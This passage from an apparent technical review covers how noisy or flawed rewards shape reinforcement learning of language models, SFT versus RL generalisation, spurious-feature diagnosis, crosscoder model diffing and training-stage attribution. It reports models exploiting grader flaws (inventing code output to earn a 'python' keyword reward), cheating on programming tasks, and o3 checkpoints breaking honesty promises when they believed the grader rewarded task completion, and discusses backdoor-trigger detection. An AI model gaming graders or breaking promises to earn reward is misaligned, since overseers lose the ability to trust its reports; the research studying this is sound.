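The expected reward therefore rises with accuracy only if J is positive, meaning that right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Subtracting the average reward leaves an expected advantage of J(1 − a) for a right answer and −J·a for a wrong one. Suppose a checker passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If 40% of the model's answers are right (a = 0.4), the average reward is 0.5, and the expected advantages are +0.3 and −0.2. A perfect checker would double both advantages without changing their signs.

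Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the share p of wrong answers under GRPO:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, so random errors change how long training takes but not its final result. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and if J is negative, p rises towards one. The model also learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong (p = 1), because there are no right answers to reinforce.

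The kind of error the checker makes affects how fast p shrinks. If the checker never rejects a right answer, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so cutting the model's remaining errors by a factor of 100 requires training for ten times as long. If it rejects some right answers, p shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same improvement requires training for 100 times as long.

Experiments support the role of J but not the prediction that training always reaches the same end point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checking errors in RLVR. In one, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a Qwen model's final accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, only from 75.9% to 72.0%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though J was still 0.4. Other studies found lower final accuracy when they trained for a fixed time or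 penalised the model for moving far from its starting point. Wrongly accepting answers also did more harm than wrongly rejecting them at the same J, although according to the equation, wrong rejections should slow learning more late in training.

Real checkers usually have a positive J. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. But these averages are useful only if the errors are random.

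### Errors that repeat

A wrong answer key causes the same grading error every time. Every right answer to that question is marked wrong, so TPR is 0 and J = −FPR, which is negative if the model ever gives the key's answer. If the model learned each question separately, training would gradually replace the right answer with the wrong one.

The other questions can prevent this because the same parameters answer all of them. Yang and colleagues prove that, early in training, the right answer gains on the wrong key's answer if the share of wrong keys is below

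γG_c / (γG_c + G_n).

G_c is the average size of the advantages on correctly keyed questions, G_n is the average size on wrongly keyed ones, and γ measures how much learning from correctly keyed questions helps with wrongly keyed ones. If G_c = G_n and γ = 0.5, the limit is one third. The theorem assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key.

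They observed this in a model trained with half of the keys wrong. At first, the model's most common answer became more accurate at about the same rate on correctly and wrongly keyed questions. Later, accuracy kept rising on the correctly keyed questions and lagged on the others, much as classifiers learn the rule before they memorise wrong labels. Yang and colleagues therefore replace a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has been stable and is becoming more common. With 50% inactive keys, this raised average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks from 36.1% to 44.9%. The method would reinforce any error that the model makes consistently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 73% of questions from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

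Checkers can also repeat an error across many questions. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker with one deliberate flaw at a time.

| Planted flaw | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common mathematical format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
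| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

The two keywords affected accuracy so differently because of what the model wrote alongside them. With "Certainly", the model added the word and did the arithmetic as before. Once every answer earned a reward, the advantages were zero and learning stopped. With "python", the model learned to write code that it could not run and to make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a correct checker.

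The keywords are spurious features of the reward, and the initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage they did. The "python" flaw caused few errors at first because the model rarely used the word. The damage depended on how often the keyword appeared before training, multiplied by the average advantage of the answers that contained it. When a flaw accepted the keyword only half the time, that advantage was too small for the model to exploit the flaw.

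### The dispute over wrong and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that wrong and even random rewards could make a model much better at mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, rewards based on correct answer keys raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, random rewards raised it by 21.4, and wrong keys raised it by up to 24. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

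The wrong keys were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own answers that an automatic checker had marked as wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of them and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to match a correct answer written in a different form.

To clean the data, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, then used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to find supposedly wrong keys that matched one. They removed these keys, 16.4% of the total, which left 12,769 problems. They found no remaining errors in a final sample of 100, so the true error rate is probably below 3%. After training on the cleaned set, in which all the keys should be wrong, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on other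 mathematics competitions than after training with correct keys.

Training with wrong answer keys made the model more accurate than the original when it had one attempt per problem. But the model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format, so the gain probably came from formatting. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower than the original model's. The wrong keys were easy to match because they were the model's own mistakes, and during training it earned more than twice as much reward from them as from correct keys.

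These results apply to an extreme case. With 10% wrong keys, the average drop was 1.5 points. At a noise rate of 50%, five modified algorithms, some designed for noisy rewards, all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

Their second experiment, which is closer to practice, used BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must turn into database queries. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original or the corrected examples, and tested them on a separately corrected set. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples. Human errors did about as much harm here as entirely wrong answer keys did in mathematics, although 62% of these examples had errors and each model went through them ten times.

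Removing correct keys cannot explain the gains from random rewards, which ignore the key. Zhu and Kang tested random keys by giving each problem an arbitrary whole number as its answer, and accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the original model's. This differs from rewarding each response at random, because only responses that match the key are rewarded. When a model occasionally matches the arbitrary number, GRPO gives that wrong answer a large advantage, which may explain the drop. A coin-flip reward has a J of zero, so the theory predicts no systematic change.

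Researchers have proposed three explanations for the gains from random rewards:

- **Clipping.** GRPO limits how much an update can profit from changing a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.08, but it can fall to the lower limit of 0.72. Random updates can therefore favour tokens that are already likely. Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened a useful habit in Qwen models of reasoning in the form of code.
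- **Contamination.** *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers through which such training brings out memorised answers.
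- **Model strength.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the bias from clipping too small to carry a useful signal. It reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, and on data that it believes do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data.

Contamination best explains why the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which was newer than the model, but it doesn't easily explain the gains in other model families. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unsettled, but argue that most of the wider dispute can be resolved by separating random errors, which often do little harm, from wrong answer keys that match a model's own mistakes. The evidence comes from a narrow set of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used Qwen.

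### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than SFT?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, made an influential case that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In one task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution (OOD) test. From the same lightly fine-tuned model, reinforcement learning raised OOD accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while more SFT lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task with a changed set of directions, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%.

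*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) later found a smaller role for reinforcement learning. It tracked models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then reinforcement learning. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked early in SFT, then fell while in-distribution performance kept improving. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the lost accuracy, but it did not produce fundamentally better OOD ability than the best SFT checkpoint, and it could not repair the damage if SFT had run too long. A comparison with the last SFT checkpoint can therefore make reinforcement learning seem to add new ability when it is mostly restoring ability lost during SFT.

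Better SFT data may also prevent the harm. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces much of the failure to training prompts that always contain the same instructions. If a king counts as 10 in every prompt, a model can ignore that instruction and still answer correctly. Varying the instructions helped models follow new ones, and demonstrations with worked reasoning helped them with harder problems. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on a box-pushing puzzle. How the two methods compare therefore depends heavily on the demonstrations.

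Reinforcement learning can improve performance outside its training subject. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, training on mathematics with 10% inactive keys raised average accuracy on three science and general-knowledge tests from 27.7% to 60.9%. Increasing the share of inactive keys to 50% reduced that average by only 3.7 points, less than half the loss in mathematics. The original model scored only 35.8% on a test of school science questions, so some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers properly. The experiments did not include an SFT comparison.

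Noisy rewards can also damage unrelated abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, a small Llama model's accuracy on the same school science test fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training with uncorrected reward noise.

SFT can introduce behaviour that reinforcement learning later amplifies. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained six models on demonstrations, 1.2% of which contained cheating on a programming task. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. The study suggests that cheating can pass from one stage to the next, but it included too few models to estimate reliably how often this happens.

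### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do whatever it believes the grader, the automated process that scores its answers, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. What the grader rewards then resembles a spurious feature in a dataset with no minority group.

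To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues taught two copies of a model opposite things about the grader. They fine-tuned the first copy on invented articles and memos in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the second on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the style its documents link to the grader 70% of the time and the second uses that same style 20% of the time, the grader's influence is 50 percentage points.

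Reversing both preferences matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference might act as if users shared it. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short programming tasks, the method identified the right target each time.

The researchers then tested checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. In the documents, the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership.

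| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before the extra fine-tuning, the later checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. For the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing the two columns partly corrects for this.

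The grader's influence also tended to grow across 14 coding tests, although the trend varied between them. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. In a separate experiment, training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased the grader's average influence from 33 to 86 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one side, and their results cover only the kinds of task they tested. The o3 checkpoints are not the released model.

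### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. If a behaviour appears in a share π of responses and has an average advantage Ā, each batch adds an amount proportional to π·Ā to the behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to choose it. π·Ā also determined how much damage the keywords did in the arithmetic experiment. The report found that behaviour after SFT helped predict the final model's behaviour, but that predictions were more accurate when they also used the advantage under the reward.

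This suggests why a general strategy could outgrow narrower ones when training is varied. Suppose a habit that works in only one type of task appears in 20% of responses to that task, while reward-seeking appears in 1% of responses to every task, and both have the same average advantage. With five equally common types of task, the habit makes up 4% of all responses and initially grows faster. With 100 types, it makes up only 0.2%, and reward-seeking grows faster.

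*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. These measurements can be used to test explanations of how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

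Varied training data are a standard remedy for spurious features, but they can't remove reward-seeking if the model correctly anticipates what each grader will reward, since the strategy then earns full reward in every domain. The o3 results are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it, because they compare earlier and later checkpoints of one run instead of runs with more and less varied tasks.

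## Diagnosing the failure in a trained model

A drop in accuracy can have different causes. A model that does badly at a new hospital may depend on a spurious feature, lack features that work there, or have memorised wrong labels. Developers therefore need a separate test for each failure before they look for the training stage responsible.

### A test for each failure

To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, developers change only that feature in an input and see whether the prediction changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) define a "spurious score" for this. They take images that lack the feature and that the model does not already assign to the class associated with it, add the feature, and calculate the share of predictions that switch to that class. If adding a hospital's tag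 to 200 such X-rays switches 180 predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. They treat a score above 0.85 as reliance on the feature and a score below 0.1 as no reliance.

The earlier tests with borrowed sentence patterns and with video questions asked without the video are of the same kind. Comparing accuracy on existing images with and without the feature gives weaker evidence, because those images may differ in other ways. Pasting a meaningless patch of the same size is a useful control, since any alteration may confuse a model.

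Testing domain generalisation requires data from a domain that no training stage has used. A hospital missing from the fine-tuning data may still have supplied images for pretraining, in which case a good score on its data would be little evidence that the model generalises. This overlap is hard to rule out when the pretraining data were collected from the web, unless the test data are newer than the model.

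For label noise, developers measure how often the model's predictions on mislabelled training examples match the given label (the share M from the first section) and the corrected label (the share R). If both shares are low, the model has learned neither label and the examples may be difficult. People have to correct the labels, and they should recheck a random sample, because rechecking only high-loss examples would miss the wrong labels that the model has already memorised. With a language model, developers can compare the probabilities of the wrong answer and the corrected one.

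### Following the tests across checkpoints

Running the same tests on the same examples at several checkpoints shows when each failure appeared. The next table gives invented figures for a classifier of ten animal species, trained on photographs from wildlife cameras at several sites. Most foxes in the training photographs are standing in snow, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong.

| Invented test results | Epoch 1 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 20 | Epoch 100 |
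|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new photographs from the training sites | 70% | 85% | 90% | 84% |
| Photographs that switch to "fox" when snow is added | 60% | 38% | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy at a site absent from every stage | 58% | 72% | 61% | 57% |
| Mislabelled images given their wrong training label (M) | 4% | 2% | 2% | 88% |
| Mislabelled images given their true label (R) | 68% | 84% | 88% | 9% |

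The classifier relies on snow most at the first checkpoint and less once it has learned to recognise foxes. Accuracy at the new site peaks at epoch 5 and then falls by 11 points, while accuracy at the training sites is still rising. The other two failures don't explain this fall, because M is still close to chance and the classifier now relies less on snow. Memorisation comes last, between epochs 20 and 100, and lowers accuracy at all the sites.

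Real curves are rarely so easy to separate. An earlier stage may also cause a failure that appears later, as with the cognitive biases that depended on pretraining but were barely visible before fine-tuning. The checkpoint at which a failure appears can therefore help locate its origin but is not enough to establish it.

### When nobody suspects the feature

Someone has to suspect a spurious feature before they can test for it. Ordinary test sets are little help because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, they often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Many researchers have hoped that methods for explaining predictions would reveal the feature instead.

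In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested 15 methods that produce a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. They trained a network on images that showed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could then tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when they contained no animal, so it had learned the spurious feature. The researchers compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

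In one study, heat maps did not reveal wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then compared heat maps of the same image from two networks, one trained on the image's wrong label and the other on its right label. The similarity between the maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method.

They also asked 54 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling dog-breed classifiers. With three kinds of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the image background. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

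In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They compared models that relied on the planted feature with models that did not. The table shows how closely heat maps of tagged images matched a map that marked only the tag, with the range across four methods.

| Images | Model that relies on the tag | Model that does not |
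|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The heat maps often marked the tag even when the model ignored it, so a marked tag is poor evidence that the model relied on it. Similarly, the attention head that concentrated on text in chest X-rays may not show that the model relied on the text. The heat maps also did not reliably identify the blur.

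Two other kinds of explanation had different weaknesses. Concept activation measures how much a concept the user chooses affects a prediction. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when the user thought to test for them. It missed the blur. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction helped only if the user began with an image that contained the planted feature.

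Two hundred people then rated models using one of these explanations or none. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives median ratings on the same scale.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Sound model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
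| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew what to look for and used concept activation rejected the spurious model. Heat maps and concepts lowered the others' rating only slightly, from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about some explanation methods. However, it also evaluates them by comparing models with and without a spurious correlation, and a developer with one suspect model usually has no clean version for comparison.

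### Generating suspects and testing them

Later methods look for patterns across many examples instead of relying on a person to notice something in one. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, group the sounds that explanations repeatedly highlight and let people listen to each group. They found, for example, that one classifier used laughter to predict applause. The researchers had controlled the spurious correlations when they selected the data.

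*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automatically finds possible spurious correlations in text data and tests whether a classifier relies on them. A language model first reads unlabelled examples, proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and writes each pattern as a short program that returns true or false. The researchers keep the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then edits the pattern out of an example without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 had kept the right answer.

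They applied this to classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns found in the data, the edits confirmed that BERT used nine and that RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining, used six. One pattern raised the odds of a label about tenfold, yet neither model used it, so a strong correlation in the data does not show that a model relies on it.

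On the toxic comments, without access to the annotations, the method found patterns that covered six of the eight annotated identities but missed "male" and "female". Using the patterns to balance the data for last-layer retraining raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in a published result that used hand-labelled groups.

One of the confirmed patterns was derogatory language, which is arguably a core feature of toxicity, so a person still has to decide which features are spurious. The method also misses anything a short program can't detect, such as tone or topic. An edit may remove several patterns at once, and the measured effect is then an upper limit for each.

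### Comparing the activations of two checkpoints

Developers can also use model diffing to look for what changed inside a model, without choosing a behaviour to test. For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Researchers approximate these as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, and work out what a direction represents from the inputs that activate it. A direction that appears only after fine-tuning might represent a spurious feature that fine-tuning introduced.

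A crosscoder fits one dictionary to two models. It approximates the activations for input x as

h_base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,base and h_tuned(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) dⱼ,tuned,

leaving out constant terms. The strength fⱼ(x) of entry j is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction dⱼ. If the base direction has almost no length, the entry appears to be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with

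Δ = ½[1 + (‖d_tuned‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_tuned‖, ‖d_base‖)].

Lengths of 2.0 and 0.1 give a Δ of 0.975. They classify entries with Δ above 0.9 as exclusive to the tuned model and those with Δ between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

Many entries that look new are artefacts of how the crosscoder was trained. The original version keeps the number of active entries low with a penalty of fⱼ(‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,tuned‖) for each entry, which can mislead in two ways:

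- **Complete shrinkage.** If a concept plays a small part in the base model, representing it there may cost more in penalty than it gains in accuracy. Training then shrinks the base direction to zero.
- **Latent decoupling.** A shared entry with directions of length 1 costs 2f. Two separate entries, one for each model, cost f + f, which is the same. The crosscoder can therefore represent a shared concept as if each model had its own.

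To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues scale a supposedly new entry to best fit each model's activations, then divide the base model's scaling factor by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the entry is new, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, to detect decoupling, and for the part it misses, to detect shrinkage.

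In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, most of the 3,176 apparently new entries failed this check. An alternative called BatchTopK largely solved the problem by replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active entries per batch, so splitting a shared concept into two entries uses up an extra place. Adding the half of its new entries with the highest Δ to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

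### The corrections of 2026

BatchTopK crosscoders can still miss real differences, because a shared entry helps to reconstruct both models, while an exclusive entry helps with only one. To address this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some entries for each model that cannot contribute to the other. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts, this design recovered more of them but usually gave more false positives. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) compared the two designs on a model before and after reinforcement learning and found no significant difference in their effect on the base model's tool use.

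Fine-tuning on narrow data is harder still to diagnose, because it may change the activations only slightly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations and lets only the non-shared entries reduce it. In ten models with planted behaviours, such as belief in a false fact, this method found entries that strengthened or weakened the behaviour when adjusted. Earlier crosscoders did not find entries with comparable effects. But a simpler method without a dictionary did about as well, so a crosscoder may not be necessary for this.

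*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) fits the dictionary only to activation differences. The test was to find a planted trigger, which resembles a spurious feature because it changes the model's output without determining the right answer. In one late layer, all the entries this method picked out were correct, compared with 62% of a crosscoder's. It found only 25% of what it should have, though the crosscoder found less, at 15%.

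None of these corrections fully distinguishes a new concept from an old one whose direction has rotated. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) sorts shared entries by the angle between their two directions, which at least identifies those that have rotated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating every apparently exclusive entry as a hypothesis. The next step for a suspected spurious feature is to change it in the input and measure the effect.

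### Following an entry from one stage to the next

Stage-wise dictionaries make rotation easier to study. Researchers fit a dictionary to an earlier model, then continue fitting it to a later one. Each entry keeps its place, so they can compare its direction before and after. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models trained to use images. It selected entries that had rotated, responded to images and became active in questions about a particular task, such as judging where objects are.

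They then removed the same ten directions from PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning. Removal lowered accuracy on spatial questions by an average of 3.2 points before tuning and 12.3 points after. For "right side of", the loss grew from 2.1 to 30.6 points, so instruction tuning seems to have made the model depend on that direction. For "ahead of", the loss was 10.3 points both times, which suggests that the model already depended on that direction before tuning. The researchers chose the ten directions for their large effects after tuning, which exaggerates the average increase.

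The shared starting point mattered. When the researchers fitted a dictionary to another model from scratch, removing its ten best candidates hardly changed spatial accuracy, whereas removing the stage-wise entries lowered it by 10.1 points. Developers could use the same procedure to check whether a model already depended on a spurious feature before a given stage, although this study did not test any spurious features.

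### Why no single layer holds the failure

If one layer contained the spurious feature, developers could inspect or retrain that layer alone. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* by dividing image classifiers into six blocks of layers. They trained some blocks on clean data and, in parallel, the others on data with a spurious correlation, so that each block could adapt to the others. The table shows how the extra errors caused by the correlation were distributed in ResNet-18 as the researchers added blocks, starting from the input.

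| Share of the extra errors | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the spurious feature: watermarks | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Learning the spurious feature: Waterbirds | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Learning the spurious feature: CelebA | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Losing the core feature: Waterbirds | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |

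The network built up the spurious feature over several blocks, earlier for watermarks than for gender in the celebrity portraits. It lost the core feature mostly near its end. On Waterbirds, the spurious correlation raised the error rate from 2.1% to 18.2%. Training only the last block on clean data would have avoided about two-thirds of that increase, which helps explain why last-layer retraining works on this dataset. The rest came from the earlier blocks.

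In all four architectures tested, the failure was spread across several blocks, and its distribution among them varied with the data and the architecture. A model diff of one middle layer can therefore miss part of the problem. These results are for image classifiers of modest size and may not carry over to language models.

### The case for studying training itself

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers spend too much effort describing and repairing finished models and too little explaining how training produces their behaviour. They want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, intervene when a run is going wrong and eventually design training to produce the desired properties.

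Later research found that neurons that respond to a single class, which once seemed key to how networks work, were left over from early training and harmed performance. Heat maps and sparse dictionaries can look meaningful even for untrained networks, so the network at its random initialisation is a useful control. Dictionaries fitted from different random starting values can also learn different entries, which is another reason to check the results of a model diff.

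Biderman and colleagues also argue that many repairs made after training fail unpredictably because nobody understands the cause of the problem, though they accept that repairs are often necessary. Their argument responds to the view that testing and repairs after training are good enough, and that safety problems are too urgent to wait for a theory. Their best example of successful prediction is the final pretraining loss, which developers can forecast from smaller runs. Predicting biases and robustness is still largely an open problem. For instance, nobody knows how to choose the share of women in an image generator's training data to get a given share in its outputs.

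Their argument therefore supports saving and testing checkpoints more strongly than it supports replacing tests of finished models. For example, testing only the final SFT checkpoint could not have shown that some language models' OOD accuracy had peaked early in SFT. Developers have to save checkpoints during training to make such comparisons, and few can afford to repeat a large run to recover them.

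## Measuring how much each stage contributed

Tests at successive checkpoints show when a failure appeared, but a later stage might have produced the same failure anyway. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate how the finished model would differ if a given stage were left out and the rest of training stayed the same. They make this estimate from the record of a single training run.

### The effect of skipping a stage

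Let θ_K be the parameters after all K update steps, and θ_K(0_S) the parameters that training would have reached without the steps in stage S. For a test example x and a measure of performance γ, the effect of the stage is

τ_S = γ(x, θ_K) − γ(x, θ_K(0_S)).

In the version without the stage, the parameters and the optimiser's momentum stay fixed during that stage's steps, and all other steps use their original data. This definition of a stage's contribution comes from the potential-outcomes approach in statistics, which compares what happened with what would have happened under a different treatment. Researchers observe only one of the two outcomes, so they must estimate the other or train the model again.

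Zhang and colleagues measure performance by the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a chosen label. If the finished model gives a label a probability of 0.8 and the model without the stage would have given it 0.5, the stage's effect is ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47. A positive effect is an improvement if the label is the right answer. Researchers can also use the value of a spurious feature as the label, in which case a positive effect means that the stage made the model follow that feature more closely.

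### Following one update to the end of training

The Accountability Attribution Score (AA-Score) estimates this effect one update at a time. It assumes that developers train with SGD, momentum and weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. If g_k is the average gradient for batch k, η_k the learning rate, μ the momentum factor and λ the strength of weight decay, each step computes

v_{k+1} = μv_k + g_k + λθ_k

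θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_k v_{k+1}

where v, the velocity, carries earlier gradients forward.

Step t changes the parameters by −η_t v_{t+1} and the velocity by v_{t+1} − v_t. The training record contains both changes, so neither needs to be estimated yet.

Later steps then enlarge, shrink or turn the difference. Let a_k be the difference in parameters, and b_k the difference in velocity, between the run with step t and the run without it. A small difference a_k changes the next gradient by about H_k a_k. Here H_k is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature. Substituting this into the update rule gives

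b_{k+1} = (H_k + λI)a_k + μb_k

a_{k+1} = [I − η_k(H_k + λI)]a_k − η_kμb_k

Zhang and colleagues write the two lines as a single matrix, M_k, applied to a_k and b_k together. Applying the matrices of all the later steps in turn gives E_t, the estimated effect of step t on the final parameters. The score of step t is the gradient of performance times E_t, ∇γ(x, θ_K)·E_t, and a stage's score is the sum of its steps' scores. E_t doesn't depend on the test example or the measure of performance, so researchers can compute it once and reuse it for other examples and measures.

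In a model with one parameter, a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum or weight decay, each later step multiplies the difference between two runs by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, because it moves both towards the same minimum. A shift of 0.5 therefore shrinks to 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17, after ten more steps. If the log-likelihood rises by 2 for each unit of the parameter, the score of the step that caused the shift is about 0.35.

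Momentum can change this result. With a momentum factor of 0.9 and a velocity of zero before the step, the same shift grows to about 1.30 after three more steps, then reverses and reaches −0.36 after ten. The shift grows at first because the step also changed the velocity, which keeps moving the parameter in the same direction.

An earlier method, DVEmb (data value embedding), is designed to estimate the effect of removing one example from one update under plain SGD, without momentum (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*). Zhang and colleagues summed its scores over all the examples in a stage and used the totals as a baseline.

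### Tests on handwritten digits

In the simplest test, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on 100 digits, one per step, with no 4s among them. At step 30 they inserted a single 4. That step scored highest for its effect on recognising the same image, and also had a strong positive effect on other 4s. Its effect was slightly negative for a 9, which looks like a 4, and close to zero for a 2.

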